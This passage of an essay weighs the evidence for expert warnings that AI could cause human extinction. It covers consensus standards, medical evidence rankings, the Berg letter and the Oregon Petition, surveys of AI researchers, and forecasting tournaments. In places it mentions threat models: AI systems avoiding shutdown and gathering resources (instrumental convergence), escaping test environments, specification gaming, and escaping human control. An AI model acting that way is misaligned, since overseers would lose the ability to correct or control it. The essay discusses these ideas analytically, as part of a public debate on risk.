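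There also has to be a consensus, though Miller shows that requiring unanimity would be unreasonable. If each of 100 scientists is 95 percent likely to accept some claim, there is only about a 0.6 percent chance that all of them will, but a 99 percent chance that at least 90 will. Dissent does have to be marginal, as it is on whether HIV causes AIDS. On AI and extinction, LeCun is as distinguished as the people he disagrees with, and researchers' estimates vary enormously in surveys, so dissent is not marginal. By this standard, the field has no consensus that extinction is likely.

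Even a real consensus can be wrong for decades. From the mid-1950s, most medical researchers believed that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to change his colleagues' minds, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for discovering their role in ulcers. Miller uses the case to show that unrelated biases can push people towards the same mistake.

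A consensus that fails Miller's test may still be right, but the agreement itself gives outsiders no additional reason to believe the claim. A critic who shows that the extinction statement is not a knowledge-based consensus has removed one argument for taking the risk seriously, but still has to answer the arguments that individual signatories make.

### Why medicine ranks expert opinion last

Sceptics who want harder evidence can point to medicine, where expert opinion ranks low. For questions about treatment, the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's *Levels of Evidence* (2009) puts systematic reviews of randomised trials at the top level and "expert opinion without explicit critical appraisal" at level 5, the lowest. JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion Definition* describes early advocates of evidence-based healthcare as "brutally explicit" in rejecting opinion as a basis for decisions.

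Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman write in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* that systematic methods make bias or chance less likely to mislead researchers, and that published methods let others judge the quality of the work. An experienced surgeon assessing an operation may remember its successes better than its failures, or may have a career invested in it. If the surgeon gives only a conclusion, others can't judge the evidence behind it.

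Schünemann and colleagues distinguish expert opinion from expert evidence. A surgeon who reports operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is giving evidence, while one who says that the operation works is giving an opinion. By this distinction, Jacob Coxon's account of what colleagues at Anthropic had told him is evidence, although he did not collect it systematically. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is an opinion, as is any assurance that AI will never threaten anyone's survival.

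The lowest level in the Oxford table also includes conclusions from physiology, laboratory research or "first principles" without studying patients. Most reasoning about extinction would belong there, on both sides. The argument that AI systems will seek power and the argument that people will simply switch them off are both reasoning from first principles. Because the systems that might cause extinction do not exist yet, experiments on current models resemble the laboratory research that doctors hesitate to apply to patients.

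Doctors can still act on low-ranked evidence. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine allows level 5 evidence to support a recommendation, though only one of the weakest grade, D. When the evidence is flawed but a patient needs advice, it tells doctors to "give the advice, but alert the advisees to the flaws".

Doctors often rely on expert opinion when they lack direct evidence. In *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?*, Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues examined 69 medical guidelines that used the term "expert opinion" and found that it applied to 907 of their 2,390 recommendations. In 91 percent of those cases, the guidelines gave no reason for using the label. Where they did cite evidence, it mostly came from studies of a somewhat different question. The sample included only guidelines that used the term, so it cannot show how common the practice is across medicine,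 but it does show that guideline writers give advice without direct evidence and that many of them explain themselves poorly.

In *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019) call the distinction between evidence-based and consensus-based guidelines misguided, because both need consensus. A trial can measure how many months chemotherapy adds to a patient's life, but people still have to judge whether those months are worth the side effects. Similarly, no experiment will determine how much economic growth a government should give up to reduce a small chance of catastrophe.

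Medicine also has a method for when research is missing. For a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare clotting disorder, developers used a structured form to ask specialists how many patients they had seen and how well various treatments had worked. They combined the answers, rated the certainty of the result as very low, and gave it to the panel that wrote the recommendations. Schünemann and colleagues accept such expert evidence when research is unavailable or inadequate, but not as a replacement for research that exists. A signed letter involves none of these steps and records only the conclusion, so it would not count as expert evidence even under the relaxed rules for rare diseases.

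### Which experts are relevant

Walton's second question, whether the expert's field includes the claim, is the most awkward one for the extinction statement. For AI to cause extinction, somebody would have to build a sufficiently capable system, the system or its users would have to do something catastrophic, and everyone would have to fail to stop it or recover. AI researchers know most about the first step. Security specialists are better placed to judge whether a hostile system could take over computer networks, and epidemiologists are better placed to judge whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. Historians and disaster researchers know more than AI researchers about how societies collapse and how often they recover.

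Understanding a technology's dangers can require experts from outside the field that built it. The physicists who designed nuclear weapons could calculate the size of an explosion, but for nearly forty years they missed what may be the weapons' deadliest effect. In 1983, atmospheric scientists argued that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, an effect now known as nuclear winter. Scientists still disagree about how severe it would be.

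A person can be brilliant at designing neural networks and bad at estimating probabilities, because researchers find out quickly whether a network works but get very little feedback on whether a ten-year prediction was sensible. Good forecasters have practice estimating probabilities but may not understand the technology, and no one has practice forecasting human extinction.

Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has an unusually large stock of true beliefs about the main questions of a field and can use them to answer new questions. In the weak sense, an expert knows the existing evidence and what leading researchers think of it. There are certainly experts on AI extinction in the weak sense. There may be some in the strong sense too, but nobody could identify them, because nobody can check their answers.

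Only a small number of people have studied the whole chain of events, and their agreement is hard for outsiders to use. According to a passage quoted on the blog Vridar (2025), when hundreds of people in different places, institutions and professions agree, it is usually safe to treat the group as large enough. If only a handful of experts are competent to judge, they may well know the answer, but outsiders have to follow the reasoning themselves because the agreement of so few shows little by itself. Supporters of the extinction statement have a large enough group only if they count people who are experts on one step of the argument.

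AI researchers' opinions are still highly relevant to some of the claims that matter for policy. They are the right people to ask whether anyone knows how to make a very capable system reliably follow instructions. If they say no, a government can ask companies for better safeguards without having a theory of societal collapse. Researchers have less authority when they go on to estimate the probability that everyone will die. LeCun likewise has less authority when he goes from describing the limits of current models to concluding that there is nothing to fear.

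### The Berg letter and the Oregon Petition

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* called *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Researchers had just learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. The signatories feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape from a laboratory and spread among people. They admitted that their concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", but they asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment until scientists better understood the hazards.

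Other scientists largely complied with the pause on recombinant DNA experiments, although nobody had shown that the experiments would harm anyone. In February 1975 an international meeting at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the following year.

The eleven signatories had sat on the same committee, so their opinions were not independent, and by the formula above they might have counted as two or three. But the letter explained what could go wrong and named the experiments that worried them, so other biologists could judge the reasoning. Berg had made some of the first recombinant molecules, and two other signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the method for copying them in bacteria. The signatories were asking for limits on their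 own research, so it would be hard to accuse them of self-interest.

The signatories were mostly molecular biologists, however, and the danger they described was an epidemic. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that such experiments could not turn the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium into an epidemic pathogen. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules at the end of 1978, and no such epidemic has happened. Consulting the missing specialists made the danger look smaller in this case, whereas it had made the danger from nuclear weapons look worse. Any claim about whether experts on pandemics or collapse would confirm or dispel the fears of AI researchers is therefore a guess.

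Both sides of the AI debate can cite the Berg letter. It shows that governments and scientists can reasonably take precautions on expert judgment alone, but also that a sincere warning from a field's best scientists can turn out to be exaggerated. The precautions were easy to defend because they were narrow and temporary, and gave researchers time to test the danger in secure laboratories. Testing will not settle the question of extinction as clearly, and few AI companies would give up their main business as readily as biologists postponed two kinds of experiment.

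The Oregon Institute of Science and Medicine, a small private organisation, started circulating the Oregon Petition in 1998 to persuade the US government to reject the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The petition stated that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases from human activity would cause catastrophic heating. The organisers eventually counted 31,487 American signatories, including 9,029 with doctorates. The total was about ninety times the number of names on the extinction statement at its launch.

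Anyone with a bachelor's degree in a scientific subject could sign the petition. By the organisers' figures, 39 of the signatories were climatologists, while more than 3,000 had trained in medicine. Well over ten million Americans had a suitable degree, so roughly 0.3 percent of those eligible had signed, and the total is almost no evidence of what the other 99.7 percent believed. In 2001 *Scientific American* tried to contact a random sample of 30 signatories who claimed a doctorate in a field related to climate. It identified 26 of them, of whom 11 still agreed with the petition. Only one of the 11 was an active climate researcher.

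The organisers also seem to have understood the appeal of peer review. They sent the petition out with an article that had not been peer-reviewed, in a format that closely resembled a paper from the National Academy of Sciences' journal. The Academy publicly dissociated itself from the petition.

Anyone who believes the extinction statement because hundreds of scientists signed it has to explain why the 31,487 signatures on the Oregon petition should not count for more. The best explanation is that Hinton and Bengio work in the field they are warning about, whereas most of the Oregon signatories did not. But that explanation covers only the signatories who work in the field, which makes the list considerably shorter, and it doesn't account for the unknown number of researchers who would have refused to sign.

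Readers of the Oregon Petition could also compare it with decades of temperature records and published climate research, most of which contradicted it. No comparable measurements exist on whether AI will cause extinction, so people who trust the wrong experts on that question will find it much harder to discover their mistake.

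## Surveys and forecasts of extinction risk

Surveys can supply much of what signed letters lack, because the organisers contact everyone on a list and count responses from people who are unworried as well as those who are worried. The organisers can also ask for probabilities, which distinguish a researcher who gives extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance from one who expects it.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field several times since 2016. Its October 2023 survey produced the widely quoted figure of a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the full results.

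### The 2023 survey of AI authors

Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk. Of those contacted, 15 percent (2,778 researchers) took part.

Every participant received a general question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence") and then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each participant was also randomly assigned one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

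| What participants estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A median of 5 percent means that the middle answer was 5 percent when the researchers' answers were ranked. It does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect a catastrophe. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against this confusion. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large numbers. For the second wording in the table, it was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median. People can therefore quote the survey accurately and still alarm or calm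 an audience by choosing the mean or the median.

In the survey, 68 percent of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Anyone who cites the survey as proof that the field expects disaster, or that it sees no danger, has misread it.

In the third row of the table, the median for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI is 10 percent, twice the median for AI causing either outcome in any way. Loss of control is only one of those ways, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. The answers differed less than the medians suggest, because people give round numbers. The share who gave at least 10 percent rose only from 47 to 51 percent, which was enough to move the median from 5 to 10, and a difference of that size could be chance. Still,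 respondents did not give the narrower event a clearly lower number, as they should have if they were estimating carefully.

Wording mattered far more when Grace and colleagues asked about dates. Participants gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Participants who had to name a year for a given probability also expected machines to master every task in 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who had to name a probability for a given year.

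The most extreme case of this kind comes from a different study, which Grace and colleagues cite as evidence against their own results. Members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who really means one in a million would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5, and that researchers who have thought longest about the subject give somewhat higher numbers than the rest. Her first argument is persuasive for the median, but it doesn't show what participants would have answered if they had seen the lightning example.

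### The people who did not answer

About 85 percent of the invited researchers did not take part. On the general question, 38 percent of 2,704 people, or about 1,030, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance. The share among all 20,000 invited researchers would be about 5 percent if every nonrespondent had given a lower figure, and above 90 percent if they had all given at least 10 percent. Neither extreme is believable, but even the lower one means that about a thousand publishing AI researchers put the chance that high, roughly three times as many people as had signed the extinction statement on the day it appeared.

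Grace gives several reasons to think the real bias is small. Of the people who answered any question, 95 percent finished the survey, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Only about 10 percent said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been committed safety researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to take part and gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their underrepresentation might raise the overall estimate.

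Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, so activists cannot have produced that number. The finding is weaker evidence about extinction itself. If people who have barely thought about the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5 percent may be little more than what a cautious scientist says about something that seems unlikely but possible.

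Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to AI Impacts' 2023 survey because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She told *Scientific American*, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys probably attract junior people, who get less email. An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers supports her guess. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that its respondents had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it, than people who didn't respond. In the 2023 survey, however, seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose researchers might have ranked the dangers differently.

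### What the journal's reviewers approved

The paper, which includes probabilities of human extinction, appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Reviewers of a survey assess how the researchers chose the sample, worded the questions and analysed the answers. They cannot check whether 5 percent is the right probability of extinction, so the paper's publication does not provide the proof that opponents of regulation have asked for.

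Grace and colleagues conclude that many AI researchers think extinction is a real possibility. Peer review makes that conclusion more trustworthy, and it is the claim that the Center for AI Safety hoped to make common knowledge. But they caution that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", that their participants are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and that the answers vary so much that most of them must be far from correct.

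Some of the participants' other predictions can already be checked. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI systems were solving such problems by 2026. The participants were wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive, a subject AI researchers know more about than the survival of humanity. The error also suggests that they may have underestimated the speed of progress, so it gives little reason to think they are exaggerating the danger.

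### Dietterich's and van Erven's objections

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He pointed out that some questions required participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He said almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion.

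That criticism of the general question is fair, but the three questions about extinction or disempowerment do not contain the assumption, and participants who answered them were more likely to give at least 10 percent. The instruction to imagine such a machine therefore cannot alone explain the high answers. Dietterich also doubted that most participants had carried out a careful risk analysis, and nobody had asked them to justify their numbers. This objection is sound, since nobody can carefully analyse the fate of humanity in a questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes.

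Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no details of how or when it would happen or what the AI could do. The extinction statement is just as vague. Van Erven also believed that such vague notions distract from harms that are already happening. This second objection may be right, but it concerns how people use the results.

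Critics also objected that AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Grace replied that she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against extinction. In her FAQ she added that funding for such work was easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 paying participants to reduce bias only to reintroduce it for a donor. The full questions and anonymised answers are public, so sceptics can reanalyse them instead of taking her word.

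### When researchers choose their own worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In the summer of 2024, the University College London (UCL) team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let people answer in their own words.

The researchers invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers on a public preprint server and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, of which 3,718 included an answer to this question. They sorted the answers into about fifty categories, allowing up to three per person. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4 percent, behind hype about AI.

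Karanam, who did most of the coding, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". Her categories show more concern than that answer suggests. Besides those who named existential risk, 4 percent named alignment and control, 2 percent advanced AI and 1 percent human disempowerment. Together the four categories cover about 10 percent of the sample at most, since some answers fell into more than one. This count may miss some researchers who were worried about extinction, because one who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would probably appear under malicious use. Still, extinction was plainly not the main worry of most people in the sample.

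The two surveys contradict each other much less than their headlines do. A person can think that there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Participants in the AI Impacts survey had the same priorities when asked how much concern eleven dangers deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh.

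Polls of the American public show the same gap. In 2023 YouGov asked people to pick up to three things most likely to cause human extinction, and about 17 percent picked AI, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war. When a different poll asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the median was around 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. Asking for a probability makes people consider a danger they might never have mentioned. An open question has the opposite fault, because people name only their biggest worry.

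O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9 percent thought the risks were greater. This too is compatible with the AI Impacts results, in which most respondents were optimistic but still saw some chance of disaster. People who think AI's benefits justify its risks can still support regulating it, just as countries accept the dangers of air travel and regulate aircraft.

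AI Impacts considers its own method much stronger than the UCL survey's, and gives UCL's response rate as 4 percent against its own 15. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 15 percent counts everyone who answered anything, while the 4 percent counts only the people whose answers the UCL team kept. By the broader count, UCL's rate was 7.6 percent, still about half of AI Impacts' rate. The UCL team offered no payment, but its list included researchers who publish outside the most prestigious conferences, and the team acknowledges that people who like answering such questions are not typical of the field.

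Neither survey describes current opinion. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) noted that UCL's participants answered before the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before replying. Axios wrote in September 2026 that the circumstances behind such probability estimates had changed dramatically in a year because AI had become much better at working alone, hacking and speeding up AI research. Most respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had not used a system like those of 2026 when they answered, and they may well see the risk differently now.

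### How the choice of people changes the answer

In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 percent, five times the researchers' median in 2023, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The high figure is unsurprising because the organisers had invited people who devote their careers to these dangers. It reflects the beliefs of committed specialists and is almost no evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

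Some of the 59 explained their numbers. One put extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another thought that most people today already had little control over how they spend their time. "Extinction or disempowerment" is therefore a much wider category than it sounds, and the same is true of the AI Impacts questions. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent figure refers to everyone dying. She thinks the fraction may be low, because some participants mentioned other disasters in their comments. Newspapers that reported a 5 percent chance of extinction overstated what the researchers had said.

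*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard University event on AI and extinction, who were even more worried than the specialists. Before the event began, their mean answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts one was 50.5 percent. The question was slightly different, and they chose from ranges instead of writing in a number, but the obvious explanation is that people who choose to attend such an event are more worried than people who don't.

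Results from other samples of researchers fall in between, though the questions differ too. In a 2022 survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) suggests that this figure understates how many were seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. Women (46 percent) and members of underrepresented minorities (53 percent) were more likely to agree, which doesn't fit well with the popular idea that only a few men in Silicon Valley have this fear. Only 327 of the more than 6,000 people in the field responded.

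Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about particular arguments. 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. That combination of views is sensible, but a letter that people can only sign or ignore cannot record it.

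Field also tested how well the experts knew the ideas they were accepting or rejecting. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources. The least concerned experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Safety researchers may conclude that their critics don't know the arguments, and in some cases they will be right, but worry also leads people to read about a subject. Unfamiliarity with the details doesn't by itself discredit a skeptic, since people can reasonably dismiss astrology without studying it.

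In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) on a policy survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. In the AI Impacts survey three years earlier, 35 percent said that slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 percent preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted after the events of 2026, but the two results can't establish this, because the 2023 question was about AI progress everywhere and of every kind, and the samples were different. Support for slowing down also doesn't show how likely a person thinks extinction is, since some may want more time to deal with fraud and unemployment.

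| Who answered | When | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading AI venues (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Authors of AI preprints (O'Donovan and colleagues) | June–July 2024 | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Language researchers (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*) | 2022 | Whether a catastrophe like nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agreed |
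| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Probability of extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Audience at Harvard (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Before the event | Question adapted from AI Impacts | Mean 50.5% |

A politician who wants to know what experts think could find support in this table for almost any position. The first row, though among the oldest, is the most useful guide to expert opinion because Grace and colleagues approached a whole profession without regard to its members' views.

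### Experts against superforecasters

People can answer a questionnaire with whatever comes to mind, but in a structured elicitation they also have to give reasons, read other people's and revise their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran the largest such elicitation on human extinction, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. It brought specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats together with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events.

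Grace and colleagues cite forecasts in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave 2 percent. Participants worked in teams for months, and the organisers paid them to persuade each other as well as to predict, but the experts and superforecasters ended almost as far apart as they had begun.

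Part of the reason is that debate works best when claims can be tested. Two people who disagree about next year's inflation will soon find out who was right, and each can study the other's record in the meantime. The superforecasters based their forecasts of extinction by 2100 on how rarely such events happen, while the experts based theirs on arguments about why AI is different, and neither kind of argument refutes the other. Koçak and colleagues found much the same pattern among podcast guests.

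The institute later tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. By then the sceptics understood the worried group's arguments rather well but didn't find them convincing.

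Superforecasters have the track record that Goldman thought a novice should look for, but it comes mostly from other subjects, so it gives only limited support to their lower number. During the tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3 percent that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so both groups had badly underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. However, the best available test of whose forecasts for 2100 to believe is the institute's check of the short-term predictions as a whole, which found that participants who feared extinction had been neither more nor less accurate than those who did not.

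In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel of experts and superforecasters about a disaster less extreme than extinction, in which more than 10 percent of the people alive die within five years. That would be the worst catastrophe in modern history, with more than 800 million deaths, but most of humanity would survive. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by then.

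| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question like this is better than asking for a single number because it shows how heavily experts' fears depend on the speed of progress, which anyone can follow from year to year. Davila Montenegro argues that a credible forecast should include its assumptions and what would change it, and these forecasts partly do this. By their own account, the experts should be about five times as worried about this century if AI in 2030 looks like the rapid scenario as they would be in a slow one. The probabilities are still guesses, and a 10 percent chance of mass death should not be quoted as a 10 percent chance of extinction.

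The panel also made predictions that events can test. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for the median expert and 35 percent for the public. So superforecasters do not simply dismiss dangers from AI. Superforecasters and experts both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the models had already been released. The scientists who met in London in April would have made a better forecast if they had defined their terms as strictly.

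Language models can now produce such answers too, and a study from November 2026 covered 241 of them. That is more than the number of people at the safety leaders' meeting or in the tournament, but the models' answers are not independent. Developers train the models on much the same text, including the surveys, letters and essays that human experts have written, and then adjust how they respond to sensitive questions. Many of the 241 must also be versions of a few model families. If their answers agree, whether on high or low risk, that mostly reflects what people have already written and what companies consider a suitable reply. By the formula for dependent opinions, hundreds of such answers could count for no more than a handful of independent ones, and even those would largely repeat the human experts.

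### Whether policy can use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the idea that a state which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. An insurer can justify a probability with the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can justify an asteroid warning with the asteroid's orbit and the laws of physics. For extinction from AI there are no similar past events and no accepted theory, so forecasters have only their own judgment. Putting a number on that judgment makes it look more precise without adding any evidence.

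They add that nobody can identify a person who is good at estimating such risks. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not). If an event's true probability is p and somebody forecasts f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

and lower is better. The second part is the same for everyone, so a wrong forecast costs (f − p)². Someone who says 1 percent when the truth is 0.01 percent has exaggerated the danger a hundredfold, at a cost of about 0.0001. Someone who says 50 percent when the truth is 60 percent has made a trivial mistake by comparison, but it costs 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still exaggerate every remote danger enormously.

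The mathematics is correct, but it does not support the sceptics. A forecaster who says 0.1 percent when the truth is 3 percent loses less than 0.001, so a superforecaster's record gives very little assurance that a very low estimate is correct. Sceptics who consider the experts' 3 percent too unreliable to justify a rule therefore cannot use the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to justify having none.

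Grace makes a related reply in her FAQ. She writes that every AI policy, including leaving the companies alone, is a bet about the future, and that a large number of informed guesses is often better than the unspoken guess of whichever official is in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an official can at least weigh harms that have already occurred. Grace doesn't want governments to act on the exact figures. She thinks a rough answer like 5 percent should prompt urgent and more careful study, which is close to what Dietterich asked for when he refused to take part.

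She also uses the surveys for a more modest purpose, to refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. They are better evidence on this point than any letter, because they cover thousands of people who weren't selected for their opinions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger against anyone who uses such a probability in a cost-benefit analysis. A rule that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth thirteen times as much if the risk were 5 percent as it would be at 0.38 percent. An expensive measure, such as a ban on training larger models, could therefore seem worthwhile at 5 percent but not at 0.38 percent, and a government can't determine from a survey which figure to use. The choice of figure matters less for cheaper measures. Requiring companies to report how often their models escape from test environments would be worth the paperwork at either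 figure, and the reports might eventually give forecasters something better than intuition.

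## Consensus reports that go through review

Surveys record researchers' estimates of the risk but rarely their reasons, and the extinction statement contains neither. Many of the same scientists have also worked on longer documents that cite evidence and that other specialists read before publication. These documents come closest to what sceptics have asked for, although the kind of review can vary widely.

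### The paper in *Science*

The best known of these documents, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024. It describes how AI systems might escape human control and what companies and governments should do to prevent it. A first version had circulated in October 2023.

At least six of the paper's 25 authors had signed the extinction statement: Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang and David Krueger, who had proposed the statement. All four conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety are also authors, and the paper repeats the request from Ditchley Park that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The paper therefore adds little to the number of concerned experts, although its authors also include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari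 and several scholars of law and public policy.

*Science* ran the paper as a Policy Forum, its format for policy commentary, not as a research article. The authors call it a "short consensus paper" and report no experiments of their own, so reviewers had no new data to examine. The paper doesn't describe the review, but a note about one author's job at the time of the "first submission" suggests that the authors revised the text at least once.

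The paper's 95 references are most useful where the claims are measurable. They support its claims that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year and that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Other references support parts of the mechanism, such as specification gaming. The sources range from papers in *Nature* to preprints and the "About" pages of OpenAI and DeepMind.

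The paper gives no references in the paragraph that warns of human extinction. There, the authors write that people may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, and that unchecked progress "could culminate in a large-scale loss of life and the biosphere" and in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. This is a judgment about where the cited mechanisms might lead. The authors properly cite the extinction statement, as reference 1, to show that researchers have warned of extreme risks. In the same sentence, they concede that there is no consensus about how exactly such risks arise. Anyone who cites the paper as a peer-reviewed finding that AI threatens human survival is claiming more than its authors did.

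The paper gives readers some information that a signed letter doesn't. It discloses, for example, that Jeff Clune advises Google DeepMind, that Anca Dragan took a job there after the manuscript was written, and that Krueger joined the board of an AI policy non-profit. Readers can use these disclosures to apply Goldman's test of interests and biases. They can also see that the main proposal doesn't depend on extinction being likely. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want strict rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, so people who disagree about the future could agree on the rules.

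### Who writes and reviews the International AI Safety Report

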